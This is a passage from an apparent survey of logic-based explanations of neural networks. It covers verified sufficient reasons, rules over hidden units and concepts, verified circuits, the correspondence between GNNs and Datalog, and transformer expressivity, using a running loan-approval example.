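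The largest network in the experiments had about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, and its developers had trained it to be easy to verify. The table gives averages over only three images from each dataset. "Standard" means that undecided pixels stay fixed.

| Dataset and method | Pixels kept | With a counterexample | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4 h |
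| Digits, undecided pixels free | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7 h |
| CIFAR-10, undecided pixels free | 733 | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

The standard method ran for hours on each image without finding a counterexample. The new one found hundreds, and in one published example they indicate an easily recognised change from one digit to another. However, a counterexample here is weaker evidence than in the deletion algorithm, because the undecided pixels can change along with the pixel under test. The decision might have changed even if that pixel had not.

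The order of removal still greatly affects the size of the explanation. On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs, the average explanation had 737 pixels with the original VeriX order and 352 with one that De Palma and colleagues devised. Their order starts with the pixels that seem least able to change the decision, based on the verifier's bounds. They acknowledge that explanations still take around an hour per image on networks that are small by practical standards, and that applying the method to text may require substantial changes.

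### Networks that are easier to explain

Another way to get short explanations is to choose a network for which they are easy to find. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each feature, and the score is the sum of their outputs:

s(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

In a linear score, features can't interact, so freeing several lowers the worst-case score by exactly the sum of their individual reductions. If the bank used 2a + 1.5b − 0.5d − 1.5 as its score instead of as a bound, the reductions of 0.4 for debt, 0.75 for savings and 2 for income would be exact. Freeing features in order from the smallest reduction to the largest, for as long as the decision stays guaranteed, would then leave the smallest sufficient set, not merely a minimal one.

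Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this to avoid the exponential search. They first compute bounds on each feature's importance, in parallel, until the bounds are precise enough to rank the features. A binary search then finds how many features they can free, which takes about ten calls to the verifier for 1,000 features. They report that this is faster than the usual deletion algorithm, even though it solves a problem that is normally much harder.

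The restriction is severe, however. The loan network isn't additive, because h₂ depends on whether debt exceeds savings. It becomes additive if a component can take two features, with h₁ for income and savings and h₂ for savings and debt. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding the smallest explanation for such models is as hard as for general networks, even if each component takes at most a fixed number of features.

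They also describe two ways to avoid this result. The first requires the components to overlap very little. The second uses a stronger guarantee, under which the decision must stay the same even if each component receives a different value for the same free feature. For example, suppose one component outputs −2 or 3 when a feature is 0 or 1, and another outputs 3 or −2. Their sum is always 1, so it seems safe to let the feature vary. But if the first component receives 0 and the second receives 1, the sum is −4, so the stronger guarantee requires the feature to stay fixed. This guarantee allows the components to be analysed separately, but it sometimes fixes features that could safely vary. On nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues found that their explanations were nevertheless much smaller than those of the deletion algorithm, and that the models were much more accurate than purely additive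 ones.

This approach suits a bank that is still choosing its network. It can't explain a decision that an ordinary network has already made.

### Inputs that never occur

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of values of the free features, including combinations that no real applicant has. For the applicant (1, 0.5, 0.2), income alone is not a sufficient reason only because someone could have the top income, almost no savings and very high debt. If the bank has no such customers, the explanation includes a second feature only to exclude cases that don't occur. The problem is worse for images, since nearly all combinations of pixels are noise. Darwiche shows a network for which three white pixels out of 256 guarantee that it classifies an image as a 0 and not a 1, although countless images with those three pixels are ones nobody would call a 0.

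One remedy is to allow rare exceptions. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) points out that a set of features is sufficient exactly when the decision stays the same with probability 1 while the other features vary at random. A probabilistic explanation requires only a lower probability, such as 0.95. With income fixed at 1 and the other features spread evenly, the bank approves 98.4% of applicants, so income alone would qualify as a probabilistic explanation.

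The figure depends on the assumption that savings and debt are independent and evenly spread, which is false for most populations. Minimality also becomes harder to establish, because fixing another feature can make the decision less certain. For an applicant with the top income, no savings and a debt of 0.2, fixing income alone again gives 98.4%, but fixing savings at 0 as well lowers it to 75%. The deletion algorithm relies on this never happening, because otherwise a feature it kept to preserve the guarantee might become removable later.

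Yu and colleagues keep the guarantee free of exceptions but restrict it to realistic inputs. If K is a condition that all realistic inputs satisfy, a set S is sufficient under K when

for all x: K(x), and xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S ⇒ class(N(x)) = c.

Suppose the bank never accepts an application in which debt exceeds savings by more than 0.5. With an income of 1, h₁ is then at least 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5. This makes {income} a sufficient reason.

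Every sufficient reason without K contains one under K, so adding K can make sufficient reasons shorter. Every contrastive explanation under K contains one without it, so adding K can make contrastive explanations longer, since the changed input must also be realistic. For instance, changing a husband's marital status to "single" may require changing "husband" as well. Yu and colleagues learned K automatically as a set of if-then rules that hold for everyone in the training data. The table shows how K affects the average size of the smallest explanations for networks with two-valued weights.

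| Data | Sufficient reasons: without K | With K | Contrastive: without K | With K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in a US census | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Reoffending | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Lending | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

These explanations are much easier to read, but they are only as reliable as K. In one of the paper's examples, K states that every man who lives outside a family is separated. This holds for the handful of people in the example data but is false of men who never married. The learned rules were more accurate, each holding for about 99% of new cases on average. But a dataset produced about 2,000 rules, so a new applicant may well break at least one of them, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. Yu and colleagues partly address this with a procedure that lists the rules an explanation relied on, so that a person can reject any explanation that relies on a false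 rule.

A true K can also produce a strange explanation. Suppose a network approves everyone who meets at least two of three conditions, and an applicant meets only the first two. If K includes the true fact that everyone who fails the third condition meets the other two, then "this applicant fails the third condition" is a sufficient reason for approval under K. It guarantees approval, even though in the network itself failing a condition can only count against an applicant.

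## Rules about hidden units and human concepts

An explanation that lists hundreds of pixels is hard to read because a single pixel means nothing. A rule such as "if the image shows wheels and no wings, the network classifies it as a car" would be much clearer, but the input has no feature for wheels. The network may compute something like one in a hidden layer. To write the rule, someone has to find a unit, or a combination of units, that represents wheels, and then justify calling it that. The unit might respond to clocks as well, or to the road under the wheels rather than the wheels themselves. Even if it does represent wheels, the rule wouldn't describe how the network decides if later layers don't use it.

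### Rules without names

Rules about hidden units can be sound even if nobody knows what the units mean. In the loan network, "h₁ off" guarantees refusal, and "h₁ at least 0.25 and h₂ off" guarantees approval. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method behind the tool Prophecy, which finds such rules automatically:

1. Run the network on many inputs, and record its answers and which units in a chosen layer are on.
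2. Train a decision tree to predict the answer from the units' states.
3. Treat each path through the tree as a candidate rule, and discard those with exceptions in the data.
4. Ask a verifier to prove the rest. If it finds a counterexample, add conditions on more units in the layer and try again.

They applied this to one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has six layers of 50 units. A pattern in the fifth layer predicted "clear of conflict" and covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs. The verifier could prove a stricter version in five minutes, but only after they had fixed the states of 48 of the layer's 50 units, and a rule with that many conditions explains very little.

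The pattern was still useful as an intermediate step in other proofs. To prove "A implies B", the verifier can prove that A implies the pattern and that the pattern implies B. In the loan network, for example, an income of at most 0.3 and savings of at most 0.2 switch h₁ off, and "h₁ off" implies refusal. On ACAS Xu, this cut one proof from 31 minutes to 7. The verifier had not proved a second property after 12 hours. When the researchers divided it into cases that ran in parallel, the longest case took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

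They also translated some patterns back into distances, angles and speeds, which was possible because the network has only five inputs, each with a clear meaning. Experts on the system confirmed several of the resulting rules, including one they hadn't known: at a certain distance and certain angles, the aircraft's speeds made no difference to the advice.

The 2025 version of Prophecy also allows thresholds on a unit's value. In a small network for handwritten digits, it found a rule for the digit 5 with twelve conditions, which held for every test image it covered. The verifier proved this rule in 15 seconds. But the rule uses a layer of ten units that seem to be the scores for the ten digits. It requires unit 5 to exceed about 2,203 and eight of the other nine to stay below 1,779, so it nearly restates the network's answer. A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer. After 20 minutes,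 the verifier had ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and run out of time on the others. Both proofs assume that pixels and unit values stay within the ranges found in the training images, so they cover fewer inputs than the rules do.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They recorded 263,168 activations for each of 497 pictures of cars and trucks, and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP identifies the vehicle correctly. One rule for correct answers had no exceptions in the training data but held for only 67% of the test images it covered. They consider this promising, but their figures imply that CLIP was right on 100 of the 149 test images, also 67%, so the rule did no better than chance. With so many activations and only about 350 training images, some combination of activations is almost certain to fit by accident.

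### Naming a unit by overlap

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a unit by a logical formula over human-labelled concepts. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. Each unit produces a grid of activations, which shows where in the image it responds. Mu and Andreas marked the pixels where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the outlines people had drawn for 1,105 concepts. A formula's score is the number of pixels that are marked for the unit and also satisfy the formula, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions.

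Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. The search starts with the best single concepts, combines each with another concept using "and", "or" or "not", keeps the ten best results and repeats. For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A formula with ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

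On average, the best single concept scored 0.059 and the best formula of up to ten concepts scored 0.099. If a unit and its formula mark equally many pixels, a score of 0.099 means that about 18% of the pixels marked by one are also marked by the other. That score is far above chance, since two random selections of 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025. But a rule that replaced the unit with its formula would usually be wrong about where the unit responds.

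La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, checked whether a better search would help. Their algorithm always finds the best formula of a given length under the usual restrictions on its structure. Beam search had missed that formula for 9% to 39% of units, depending on the network. But among those units in a ResNet, the average score rose only from 0.073 to 0.077. The weak overlap must therefore come mainly from the units or the available concepts, not the search.

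They also found formulas that fit the data equally well but mean different things. One unit received the description "ball pit or flower, and not dining room", but "ball pit, or flower and not dining room" fit equally well. The two differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset has no such image, so nobody can tell from these data which description is right.

The formula found for a unit also depends on which activations are examined. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that looking only at the top 0.5% may mislead, because networks also use weaker activations in their decisions. They divide a unit's activations into ranges and find a formula for each, since a unit that responds strongly to wheels may respond weakly to something else.

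The method needs data in which concepts are outlined, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that it mainly suits convolutional units. Mu and Andreas adapted it to a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, using words in place of outlines. One unit tended to respond when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the model towards "contradiction". In this model, units that formulas described well tended to be active where the model was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60), so a readable unit may be a sign of a crude shortcut. In the image network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31.

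Overlap shows only that a unit is active when a concept is present. Mu and Andreas looked for evidence that the network uses the unit as its formula suggests. They pasted words or image patches into inputs to activate chosen units, and could predictably change the models' answers.

### Logic programs over filters and concepts

NeSyFOLD, which Padalkar, Wang and Gupta introduced in 2023, replaces the final layers of an image classifier with a logic program. For each training image, it measures how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds, and counts the filter as active if the response exceeds a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses. The rule learner FOLD-SE-M then finds rules that predict the class from the active filters. NeSyFOLD names each filter by comparing labelled outlines with the places where the filter responds most strongly,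 much as Mu and Andreas do.

The rules can have exceptions. For example, one rule might classify an image as a bedroom if the "bed" filter is active, unless the case is abnormal, and a second rule might make the case abnormal if the "shop counter" filter is active. This is often shorter than listing every combination of filters that indicates a bedroom. But the threshold for counting a filter as active discards how strongly it responds, so the program may disagree with the original network. Naming the filters is the last step and doesn't affect the predictions, so a wrong name makes the program's explanation false without changing its accuracy.

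Logic Explained Networks, which Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues proposed in 2021, start from named concepts instead. Each input is a number between 0 and 1 for the degree to which a concept such as "has wheels" applies, and these numbers often come from another network. Training encourages the network to use only a few concepts. To obtain a rule, the method rounds each concept to true or false and writes one conjunction for each kind of training example in a class. If cars score 0.9 for wheels and 0.1 for wings, the conjunction is "wheels and not wings". The method then joins the conjunctions with "or" and simplifies the result. Rounding can again introduce errors, because 0.55 and 0.95 both become "true" although the network may treat them differently.

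The design gives every symbol in the rule a name, but the name may be wrong. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) points out that a concept detector that learns only from final labels may take a reasoning shortcut. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) names the concepts after training. Its network learns rules about noughts-and-crosses boards whose cells contain handwritten digits in place of X, O and blank. The researchers checked which digits each of three units responded to and named the units accordingly, which is easy to do by hand with only three units and three possible meanings.

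### Sufficient reasons made of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, apply sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations to concepts instead of pixels. They don't need labelled images, because they use CLIP to turn captions that mention a concept, such as "harbour", into lists of numbers. The average of these lists gives the concept's direction in CLIP's internal space. A linear map connects this space to the hidden layer of the network they want to explain. They can then erase the concept by removing the part of the hidden layer's values that lies along the concept's direction in that layer.

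A set of concepts is sufficient for an image if erasing any combination of the other concepts leaves the network's answer unchanged. With 300 concepts, there are far too many combinations to test. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into a different one. Under this assumption, they only need to test erasing all the other concepts at once. Their experiments support the assumption but don't prove it, so a set that passes the test may not be sufficient.

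For some ship images, "harbour" alone was a sufficient explanation. A single image can have hundreds of sufficient explanations, but in each of the four cases examined most closely, five or fewer could cover all the images under at least one method of erasing concepts. The number found depended heavily on the erasure method. For images that a ResNet correctly classified as cars, one method gave an average of 548 sufficient sets per image, another gave 92, and a third gave none within the time limit.

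Some frequent explanations were strange. "Fairy" was sufficient for CLIP to classify satellite images as farmland, and one explanation for ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues suggest that such explanations can reveal a network's reliance on irrelevant concepts. The concepts may also be mislabelled. The direction for "sausage" comes from captions, and the test doesn't establish that the network uses it to represent sausages. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that poor linear maps may explain why one type of network had more implausible explanations than the others.

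Even if the concepts were named perfectly, these explanations would be weaker than the sufficient reasons made of pixels, because they cover every way to erase concepts from one image's representation but not every image that contains a harbour.

### Circuits with proofs

Another approach is to identify the parts of a network that are responsible for its behaviour. A circuit is a selection of the network's units, filters or connections, with everything else fixed at set values, such as zero. Researchers usually check on sample inputs that the circuit gives nearly the same output as the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires the outputs to stay close for every input within a small distance of the samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan place the network and the circuit side by side, give both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs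 never differ by more than a set tolerance.

The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof. "Reliable" is the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the region, which is 100% for circuits found by proof. Sizes are in units for the digits and in filters for the rest.

| Images | Sampling: size | Sampling: reliable | Sampling: time | Proof: size | Proof: time |
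|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 3 min |

The proofs require only slightly larger circuits, so the extra reliability mainly takes more time. But the method currently works only for networks small enough to verify.

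Removing parts one at a time may not give the smallest circuit. Suppose three units compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is their exclusive-or. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this can't happen if the circuit must also stay correct for every combination of values that the removed parts could take.

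A circuit with a proof can show whether later layers use the "wheel" unit. If the network gives the same answers without the unit, those answers don't depend on it. But the proof doesn't show that the unit represents wheels, since it would hold equally well if the unit were called "unit 31".

### Whether a neuron can be a symbol

Naming a single unit is difficult because it may have no single meaning. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the standard view that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons, and one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas's results partly support this view. They inspected 128 units and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. However, a unit can seem to respond to unrelated concepts merely because the vocabulary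 lacks the right word. For example, the unit described by the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape" detects vertical rails, which nobody had labelled.

If the standard view is right, rules need other symbols. Sparse autoencoders provide some by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for such features in the attention layers of GPT-2 small. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely, but "Montreal" in the same position can prevent this. About 100 rules of the first kind were enough to describe most features well, and more than a quarter of features had rules of the second kind even in the first layer. A layer can have thousands of features, so a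 hundred rules for each makes a long description. An autoencoder also reproduces a layer only approximately, so a proof about its features doesn't apply to the network unless the proof accounts for the error.

When a neuron has one clear meaning, a rule can use it directly and avoid the autoencoder's error. Mu and Andreas judged that the other 69% of the units they inspected responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. Long rules would still be a problem, because if 69% of a layer's neurons had a clear meaning and a rule used twelve chosen at random, there would be only about a 1% chance that all twelve had one.

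Even when a neuron is well named, a rule that holds for the neuron may not hold for the concept it is named after. For example, a network may output "vehicle" whenever its wheel neuron is active. But the rule "if the image shows a wheel, the network outputs 'vehicle'" is false if even one image with a wheel leaves the neuron inactive and gets another output.

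## Networks that are equivalent to logical formulas

A network's hidden units don't need names if its inputs are already logical facts and the whole network can be translated into a formula about them. This formula is equivalent to the network, whereas most extracted rules only approximate it.

People make two claims about networks and logic. One is that a particular trained network gives the same answer as a particular formula on every input, so the formula completely describes what the network computes. The other is that networks with a given architecture, whatever their weights, can compute only what some logic can express. This second claim does not determine which function a given network computes.

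### Graph networks and Datalog

Many databases consist of facts such as "company A has lent to company B" and "company B has defaulted". A graph neural network treats each company as a node and each loan as a link. Each node starts with a list of numbers for its known properties, 1 for true and 0 for false. Each layer combines a node's numbers with a summary of its neighbours' numbers, such as their sum, mean or maximum. After the last layer, the network predicts the new facts whose numbers pass a threshold.

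Datalog is a language of if-then rules about such facts. Here are two:

- Defaulted(x) ⇒ AtRisk(x)
- Lent(x, y) and Defaulted(y) ⇒ AtRisk(x)

A one-layer graph network can compute the same thing. Let D be 1 for a company that has defaulted and 0 for any other, and let

s(x) = ReLU(D(x) + max D(y)),

where y ranges over the companies that x has lent to. If the network predicts AtRisk(x) when s(x) is at least 1, it agrees with the two rules on every possible database.

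Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, prove that every graph network has an equivalent Datalog program if it meets these conditions:

- No weight is negative, though the added constants may be.
- Each layer summarises the neighbours by their maximum, their sum, or the sum of the k largest values.
- The activation function never decreases, is never negative and has no upper limit. ReLU qualifies, but the S-shaped sigmoid doesn't.
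- A threshold turns each final number into a yes or no.

The conditions on weights and summaries matter because, in Datalog, new facts never cancel a conclusion. With a negative weight on "insured", learning that a company has insurance could cancel the prediction that it is at risk. A mean has the same effect, since every healthy borrower lowers it.

A sum can also be translated into a rule, even though a rule mentions a fixed number of companies and a sum can include thousands. Suppose the score is 0.4 times the number of borrowers in default. It passes 1 at the third default, and further defaults make no difference. The equivalent rule is that x is at risk if it has lent to three different companies that have defaulted. Tena Cucala and colleagues show how to compute such a limit for every layer.

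Checking a rule is easy. For the rule about lending, we run the network on two databases. One contains only Lent(a, b) and Defaulted(b), and the other contains the same facts but with a and b as the same company. If the network predicts AtRisk(a) both times, the rule is sound, because any database that meets the rule's precondition contains a copy of one of these two, and extra facts can't lower the score.

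To get the whole program, we would list every tree-shaped rule up to a certain size and keep the sound ones. A tree-shaped rule starts at x and extends outwards through x's neighbours, one step per layer. The list is finite but can be very long. For a network with two layers, maximum summaries, one relation and two numbers per node, the paper's bound on the number of possible preconditions is 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion. Tena Cucala and colleagues present the translation as possible in principle and leave a practical procedure to later work.

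Explaining a single prediction takes much less computation. Suppose A has lent to B, C and D, and only C has defaulted. The maximum comes from C, so we can trace the prediction back to "A has lent to C, and C has defaulted". Replacing the names with variables gives the lending rule again, which is sound. In a deeper network, we trace each maximum back layer by layer in the same way.

### What the restrictions cost

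*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) measures how the ban on negative weights affects the performance of networks that predict missing links. The researchers trained each network with and without the ban. The table gives averages over five runs for networks with maximum summaries and RESCAL, a common scoring function. A scoring function determines whether a relation holds between two nodes from their final numbers. The first three datasets contain extra facts that the researchers derived from known rules.

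| Dataset | Accuracy: unrestricted | Accuracy: restricted | Sound one-condition rules | Possible one-condition rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy rules added | 92.7% | 88.6% | 104 | 605 |
| WordNet, symmetry rules added | 96.1% | 94.3% | 42 | 605 |
| WordNet, mixed rules added | 78.0% | 73.2% | 31 | 605 |
| WN18RR | 91.5% | 95.8% | 52 | 405 |
| FB237 | 58.8% | 91.0% | 4,797 | 162,000 |
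| NELL | 58.9% | 70.6% | 144 | 980 |

The restriction lowered accuracy by two to five points on the first three datasets and raised it on the others. The gain on FB237 was large, but it may be due more to overfitting or a badly chosen threshold in the unrestricted network than to that network's negative weights. The unrestricted network barely beat guessing on the test data, although it ranked the validation facts far better than the restricted one did.

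A large number of sound rules doesn't by itself show that a network is good. With another scoring function, NAM, 970 of the 980 possible rules on NELL were sound because the network predicted nearly every possible fact, and its accuracy was 53%.

The architecture also forces the network to apply some rules too broadly. One example is the rule that if x is a parent of z and z is a parent of y, then x is a grandparent of y. Morris and colleagues show that a restricted network with maximum summaries can satisfy this rule only if it also satisfies a tree-shaped rule that covers more cases, such as that every parent is a grandparent of everyone who has a parent. The network computes the numbers for x and y separately, so it cannot check that the same z connects them.

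Many graph networks take the mean over a node's neighbours, and some of these networks have no equivalent formula in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Morris and Horrocks construct such a network, which gives a node a property exactly when at least half of its neighbours have it, a condition first-order logic can't express. They therefore build a separate sound rule for each prediction. Each rule describes the node's surroundings and limits its number of neighbours, since another neighbour could lower the mean. On a university database, these rules had 25 conditions on average, or 11 when the researchers used a simpler sound rule wherever one existed. Banning negative weights lowered accuracy on that database from 97.1% to 91.5%.

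Their results also show that a network can be accurate but have few readable rules. On WordNet with symmetry rules added, the restricted mean networks were 100% accurate but averaged only 0.4 sound rules each of the simple kind they searched for. On the university data, one sound rule was that everything is a publication.

If a graph network can have negative weights, there may be no sound rules to extract from it. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) shows how to identify outputs of ordinary graph networks for which no Datalog rule is sound, and Morris and Horrocks report that such outputs are common in practice.

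### Units that compute "and" and "or"

In Łukasiewicz's fuzzy logic, "and" is max(a + b − 1, 0) and "or" is min(a + b, 1). A network unit can compute either exactly if its weights are −1, 0 or 1, its constant is a whole number, and its activation function limits the result to between 0 and 1. With p weights of 1 and n weights of −1, the unit is an "and" when its constant is 1 − p and an "or" when its constant is n. A weight of −1 negates its input. If every unit fits this pattern, we can read a formula off the network, working up from the inputs.

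Whole-number weights don't always guarantee an exact translation. On true-or-false inputs, a unit that computes a + b + c − 1, cut off at 0 and 1, means "at least two of three". Its constant, −1, lies between those for "and" (−2) and "or" (0). Leandro would split the unit into two-input units, such as "(A or B) and C", and keep the closest match. But when A and B are true and C is false, that formula is false while the original unit outputs 1.

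Leandro compared three ways to push weights towards whole numbers during training, running each ten times on six small datasets. The best method's average accuracy was between 60% and 71% on every dataset. The exact formula for the robot benchmark MONK-3 came from a single run of a method that averaged 71.4% on that benchmark. Leandro reports that no other formula in the experiments was readable without approximation. The paper also gives a heart disease formula with a reported accuracy of 85.0%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's results table, where all ten runs of the method that produced the formula scored 60.0%.

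These accuracies are low. Craven and Shavlik's ordinary networks and the trees extracted from them both exceeded 80% on a heart disease task in the 1990s. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but exactness seems to have reduced accuracy far more here than it did for graph networks.

Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, start from formulas that people have written and build a network with one unit for each statement and each "and", "or" or "not". Training adjusts how much each input counts. In one version, "A and B" has the value

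β − w₁(1 − a) − w₂(1 − b), cut off at 0 and 1.

With β and both weights at 1, this is Łukasiewicz's "and". If training lowers w₂ to 0.5, a true A and a false B give 0.5, where an ordinary "and" would give 0. Leandro objects that such units no longer match logical connectives exactly. But Riegel and colleagues describe ways to make the network follow classical logic when its inputs are either true or false. Otherwise, the formula describes the network exactly only when read with the weights.

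Each unit stores a lower and an upper bound on how true its statement is, so the network can represent "unknown" as the range from 0 to 1. Inference works in both directions. If "high income implies approval" is at least 0.9 true and "high income" is at least 0.8 true, then, with weights of 1, "approval" is at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 true. If approval is false and the implication is true, the network infers that income isn't high. A bank could build a new network this way, but couldn't use the method to translate an existing network into logical formulas.

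### What a graph network can express

*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló and colleagues, 2020) gave a limit that also applies to networks with negative weights. As Tena Cucala and colleagues summarise it, any first-order property that a graph network computes can also be written in a much smaller logic called ALCQ. Its formulas are built from properties of a node using "and", "or", "not" and statements such as "at least three neighbours satisfy this". For networks in which every step is non-decreasing, *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) proves an exact match with a similar logic that has no "not".

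Neither logic can describe a ring. For example, three companies may have each lent to the next in a circle, and six others may have done the same in a larger circle. If nothing else is known about them, all nine start with the same numbers, and each has one borrower with those numbers. Their numbers therefore stay identical through every layer, so such a network cannot be trained to distinguish the two rings.

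### What a transformer can express

The corresponding results for transformers depend heavily on assumptions about arithmetic and attention. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) use a logic that can count the positions in a text that hold a given symbol, add and compare such counts, and test properties of a position, such as whether it is even. They prove that if an encoder (a transformer in which each position can attend to the whole text) uses fixed-precision numbers and computes averages exactly before rounding, it has an equivalent formula. Conversely, every formula has an equivalent encoder, but that encoder may need unlimited precision, so the results don't show that the logic and fixed-precision encoders are equivalent.

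The logic can't express "some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s". Suppose a formula did, and let M be the product of all the numbers by which it divides positions. In the text of M zeros followed by M ones, the first 0 and the first 1 are M places apart, so their positions leave the same remainders, and swapping them leaves every count the same. The formula therefore also accepts the swapped text, which it should reject because it starts with a 1.

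Many transformers that generate text let each position attend only to earlier ones, which gives the transformer information about order. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) calls Chiang and colleagues' logic "somewhat underpowered" and uses this ordering to prove that such transformers can express more than that logic can.

In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) add a result for the original transformer design, which has an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. They also summarise work by Li and Cotterell and by Yang and colleagues that uses temporal logic, whose formulas describe order, as in "an a occurs somewhere before this b".

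| Transformer | Assumptions | What it can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Fixed precision, exact averages | At most what the counting logic expresses |
| Encoder | Unlimited precision | At least what the counting logic expresses |
| Decoder | Floating-point numbers | Exactly what temporal logic about the past expresses |
| Decoder | Real numbers, attention to a single position | Exactly what full temporal logic expresses |
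| Encoder–decoder | Floating-point numbers, ordinary attention, no information about position | Exactly the conditions on token counts up to some limit |

The limit in the last row comes from rounding, because adding 1 to a large enough total no longer changes it. Such a transformer can recognise "exactly five a's" but not "more a's than b's". With unlimited precision and still no information about position, a transformer can recognise "more a's than b's" but not "exactly five a's", because its output then depends only on proportions. Transformers in practice usually have information about position, a case that Ahvonen and colleagues leave for future work.

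### Why a limit is not an explanation

Two loan networks can have the same architecture even if one approves everybody and the other refuses everybody. A theorem about the architecture is true of both, so an applicant can't use it to learn why either network made its decision.

Some of these proofs show how to write a formula for a given network, but the formula would be unreadable. Chiang and colleagues translate the arithmetic by listing the possible inputs and outputs of each operation. An operation on two 16-bit numbers has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible pairs of inputs. The full formula would describe the network's calculations bit by bit, and a regulator would learn no more from it than from the weights.

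A limit on what a network can express can still refute a proposed explanation. If an analyst claims that a graph network flags companies exactly when they belong to a lending ring of three, the ring example shows that the claim is false, and nobody needs to inspect the weights.

In the Dagstuhl seminar report by Belle and colleagues, one group cautions that negative results about expressiveness make it hard to use formulas directly as explanations. For example, the "at least half" network does something easy to understand, yet every first-order formula gives a different answer from the network on some database. A richer logic with a symbol for "at least half" would solve this case, but someone would first have to know that the symbol was needed.

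## How logic-based explanations differ from other explanation methods

Most people who explain a network's decisions don't use logic. The best-known methods give each feature a score, show a changed input that gets a different answer, or identify parts of the network. To compare these methods with sufficient reasons, we can ask what claim each explanation amounts to, whether that claim could be false, and who could check it. We use the same example for every method, the applicant (1, 0.5, 0.2), whose loan the bank approves.

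### Scores for features

The simplest feature attribution is the gradient, which gives the slope of the score with respect to each feature at the given input. For this applicant, the gradient is (2, 1, 0) for income, savings and debt. A tiny rise in income raises the score twice as much as the same rise in savings. A tiny change in debt doesn't change the score, because savings exceed debt and h₂ is off.

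Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. It averages each feature's slope along the way and multiplies that average by the change in the feature. From a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the applicant's features get 1.2, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the score of 1.5. With a baseline of no income, no savings and the maximum debt, debt gets 0.62 instead.

LIME samples inputs around the given one, runs the network on them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving nearby samples more weight. In a small enough neighbourhood, the formula's slopes match the gradient. If the samples covered all applicants evenly and were weighted equally, the slopes would be about 1.6, 1.25 and −0.5.

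SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Let v(S) be the network's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. If we fix the features at the applicant's values one at a time, v can change at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the change in v when that feature is fixed, averaged over all possible orders.

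Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and spread the free features evenly. The averages are then as follows.

| Fixed features | Share approved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.542 |
| Income | 0.984 |
| Savings | 0.563 |
| Debt | 0.615 |
| Income and savings | 1 |
| Income and debt | 1 |
| Savings and debt | 0.625 |
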